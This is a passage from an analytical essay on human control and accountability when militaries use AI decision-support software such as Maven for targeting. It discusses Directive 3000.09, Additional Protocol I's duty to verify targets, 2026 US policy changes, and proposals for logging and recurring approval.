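Defenders of the argument can retreat to the weaker premise that whoever can refuse an act controls whether it happens. This is true, but it shows only that people control whether force is used, not whom it harms. They can also say that authorisation settles who is responsible. Kahn expects militaries to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems to commanders and operators, much as they do when ships run aground. That is a good reason to have a named person authorise each strike. But responsibility does not require control, since a captain can be responsible for a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep.

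Kahn also thinks that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that adding a person at the end of the process gives only "the nominal appearance of meaningful human control". To address this, Kahn emphasises testing, doctrine and training, because militaries have unusual power over how their members use equipment, while Bode wants to examine human choices throughout a system's life, including how people prepare its data.

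Bode's approach applies well to the operational picture, because the engineer who sets a detection threshold and the officer who writes an identification rule each have some of the control that, according to the argument, belongs entirely to the commander.

### Staff work, human error and speed

One reply is that commanders have always relied on staffs to filter what they see, and nobody thinks this leaves them without control. Control therefore does not require seeing everything.

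Staff officers and software both filter what a commander sees, but they may not be equally good at it. A commander can ask a staff officer why a site is missing from the list, and learns over time which officers are careless. If ten headquarters use the same program and it omits a site, all ten will miss it, whereas ten separate staffs probably would not all make the same mistake. Human staffs are not fully independent either, since the people who reviewed the Minab school's entry all started from the same record.

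A second reply is that people also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because American intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Headquarters that use AI should therefore be compared with real headquarters that do not, rather than with perfect ones.

A commander who obeyed a machine without checking its output might make fewer mistakes than before but would have no control. Whether that would be acceptable depends on why control matters. If it matters only because it prevents mistakes, people should give it up wherever a machine does measurably better. But accuracy is not enough if control also matters because someone must be able to justify a killing. Even if preventing mistakes is all that matters, showing that a machine does better requires error rates for people and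 software on the same task, and militaries have published very few.

Others reply that faster warning saves lives. If software detects an incoming missile two minutes sooner, people have two more minutes to reach shelter, and a false alarm does them little harm. So some outputs are worth acting on before anyone has checked them. This reasoning does not apply to a strike, where acting on a false report may kill the wrong people.

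Speed can even increase human control if a headquarters uses the time it saves to check targets. Suppose its staff prepare ten targets a day at an hour each, and software cuts the work to ten minutes per target. They gain 50 minutes to check each target if they still prepare ten a day, but no extra time if they prepare 60.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers the picture

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers only weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those that track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators or rank them, as long as an operator selects what to engage.

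Whether the directive applies therefore depends on where the software runs. If a program that labels ships as hostile runs in a destroyer's combat system, it is part of a weapon system and the directive applies. If the same program runs in a map display ashore, the directive probably does not apply, even if an officer reading that map orders the destroyer to fire.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive this way and conclude that it does not cover decision-support systems. The Pentagon dictionary's inclusion of "related equipment" in a weapon system does not undermine that conclusion, because the term refers to equipment the weapon needs to be self-sufficient, and a destroyer can fire without Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, but acknowledges that this would require a new definition.

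Applying the directive more widely would help in some ways. It requires realistic testing, data sources that staff can audit, and displays that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Such a display might have prevented the Patriot launch at the F/A-18 in 2003.

But Maven would still be exempt from the directive's best-known safeguard if the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. That safeguard requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons. The classification can also depend more on how forces use a weapon than on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone.

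In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to attacks regardless of the equipment used. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. Britain declared on ratification that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time,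 including military ones.

The protocol does not mention software or exclude machine-made evidence. A computer-vision label can contribute to verification, as a scout's report can, but its value depends on how often such labels are right. In the earlier example, only 28% of one classifier's hostile labels were correct. A headquarters that knows this figure has verified very little by reading the label, and one that never measured how often its labels were correct is hardly in a better position, because it could have done so before the fighting began.

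Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that places such as schools and homes are not being used for military purposes. The treaty does not define doubt as a percentage, so a display that shows "88% military" does not settle whether the presumption applies, especially if the remaining doubt comes from a photograph of children in the yard.

Software can also make more verification feasible. If a program can compare an old satellite image with a new one in seconds, an attacker who has that program will find it hard to argue that the comparison was impractical.

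Lack of time is a strong reason for limited human review when a missile is approaching, because the enemy sets the deadline. It is a much weaker reason when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, even at 340 strikes a day, because the attacker usually chooses that pace.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute" and said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. On that interpretation, the duty covers how a military builds and maintains its operational picture as well as how carefully someone looks at it before firing.

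### Declarations, talks and national positions

The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international statement that addresses automation bias most directly, but it is not binding. Its supporters agree that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The US State Department describes the declaration as covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. A state could claim to have complied after holding a one-hour class, because the declaration does not require anyone to measure whether trained staff catch more errors.

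A United Nations expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Kahn notes that the draft mentions automation bias. But a version from May 2025 covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A missile that a person fires at a falsely labelled building would fall outside that description, even if the person knew nothing about the label.

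The principles that NATO members adopted in 2021 apply to AI in general and require clear human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. They matter for the operational picture because NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. The principles leave members to decide how much evidence of compliance is enough.

British policy also extends beyond weapons. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and in 2024 it issued a directive on dependable AI across defence that calls for senior officers responsible for AI. Earlier British thinking emphasised speed more. Bode quotes a 2018 concept note that treats the ability to vary operators' active control as an aid to "tempo and team effectiveness". Speed and human involvement can conflict when the quickest setting is the one with the least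 human involvement.

In a 2021 paper, China said that weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, as many readers assume, then one with a working off switch does not qualify. Neither paper sets a standard for software that only advises.

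### Changes in US policy during 2026

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" strategy that would remove bureaucratic barriers to adopting AI, as Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* reports. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The memorandum took effect on signature and covers all AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition suits an operational picture better than a rule about who fires a weapon.

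The order's section on accountability is narrow. It makes commanders accountable for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The section does not mention false targets.

The order also rescinded a 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a Biden administration framework that barred intelligence reports based solely on AI unless they warned the reader. A similar warning would be useful on a machine-built map.

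Guidance on agents is developing separately. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes rules that took effect on September 8. These rules cover software production and leave open what an agent may add to a live operational picture.

Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The draft would require systems to have human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. These requirements would help people check and override the systems, if the final definitions include software such as Maven. The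 draft still needed approval from both chambers and the president's signature.

A ban on using AI for a decision can still allow AI to produce the information behind that decision. The draft would prohibit AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. A separate bill would ban the use of AI for targeting.

On September 30, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The command is not yet operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have approved its mission, plan to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and want an initial capability by October 1. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, although the memo says the defence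 secretary can delegate existing powers in the meantime. The command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces, so its main effect on the operational picture may be to add many more drones as sources of data.

Policies also need staff to carry them out. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten of more than 300 projects is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by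 October 22.

### Who answers for a false picture

When a strike hits the wrong building, several people may have contributed to the mistake without any of them controlling all of it.

| Who | What they control | What they may have to answer for | Records an inquiry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Checks on individual items | Ignoring contrary evidence that was in view | What the screen showed at each moment; queries and messages |
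| Commander | Pace, compulsory checks and the final decision | Leaving no time for checks, or dismissing warnings | Orders, objections, and options that the software left out |
| Officials who approved the system | Tests, permitted uses and training | Fielding it despite known faults | Test results and the conditions of approval |
| Supplier | Design and updates | Failing to disclose or fix a defect | Software versions, changes and fault reports |

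The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual committed a crime. Individual blame is harder to establish, because a person who reasonably believed a false label usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing concluded that the aircrew who hit the Chinese embassy were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it would be inappropriate to bring criminal charges against senior leaders, because another agency had given them false information.

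Suppliers have strong protection from lawsuits in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the suit, holding that American law did not allow such claims over combat operations. A supplier can still lose contracts, but only if the government is willing to risk losing the software.

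A supplier may also fairly say that it did not create the data, as Palantir did after the Minab strike. The organisation that maintains the target database therefore needs a responsible official too. Otherwise the supplier can blame the data, the database staff can blame the commander for relying on it, and the commander can blame the display.

The operator is the easiest person to blame for a mistake because the operator acted last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bode treats agency as shared by people and machines, which describes the causes of a mistake more accurately but risks giving everyone a partial excuse. An inquiry can avoid this by asking what each person could have known and changed.

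Investigators must reconstruct the picture as it was when the decision was made. On the Vincennes, the lack of recordings from the captain's console left an important gap. An agent makes reconstruction harder because its memory, sources and model may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Running it again may produce a different answer. The system therefore has to save what the agent retrieved and displayed at the time, along with its memory and model version.

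### Proposals for stronger control

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Someone who knows they will have to explain a strike has a reason to question it beforehand. The best objection is that the named person may become another crumple zone. Making a colonel accountable for a fault in a model's training does not enable the colonel to find it. The proposal would work better if the colonel could refuse to use the system and other officials had to answer for its data and approval.

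They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. At 340 strikes a day, four 15-minute reviews per strike would take 340 hours, or about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about twice as many people as the targeting cell that used Maven in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but far fewer than the 2003 cell, which had more than 2,000. The staffing requirement is therefore a weaker objection than it first seems, although staff would need more time if they rejected many proposals.

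Procurement standards could require suppliers to build systems that can be monitored. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest demanding readable and faithful records of a model's reasoning, and a statement of what nobody can interpret. The White House order already directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from earlier AI purchases. A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract, so that is a good time to insist on logs.

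A model's explanation of its recommendation may be readable without describing what caused the recommendation. The model produces the explanation in the same way as its other text, and a buyer may be unable to tell whether it is accurate. It is safer to require logs of sources, tool calls and changes to the map, because investigators can compare them with other records.

Another approach is to limit what the software may do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system. A commander might allow it to plan fuel deliveries anywhere but to propose targets only in an area where testers have measured its errors. But delivery planners and targeting officers use the same map. If software labels a building "military depot" to help plan deliveries, a targeting officer may later see the same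 label. The limit would have to stay attached to the label, so that the display could warn the officer that nobody had approved the label for targeting.

Approval could also expire, which would force someone to review a system that had drifted from its original use. CSET recommends recurring certification of units that use these systems, with results shared among testers and data scientists. The strongest objection to expiry is that approval might run out during a war, when officials would feel great pressure to renew it without new tests. A short emergency extension with a named approver would keep the system running, but repeated extensions would let it keep running without review.

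A fixed approval period also doesn't match when software changes. If a supplier replaces the model every six weeks, about eight new versions will arrive during a one-year approval. Directive 3000.09 handles this better for autonomous weapons by requiring a new review when their algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. But an agent's memory can change without a new version, so the approval would need both an expiry date and regular tests of the agent in its current state.
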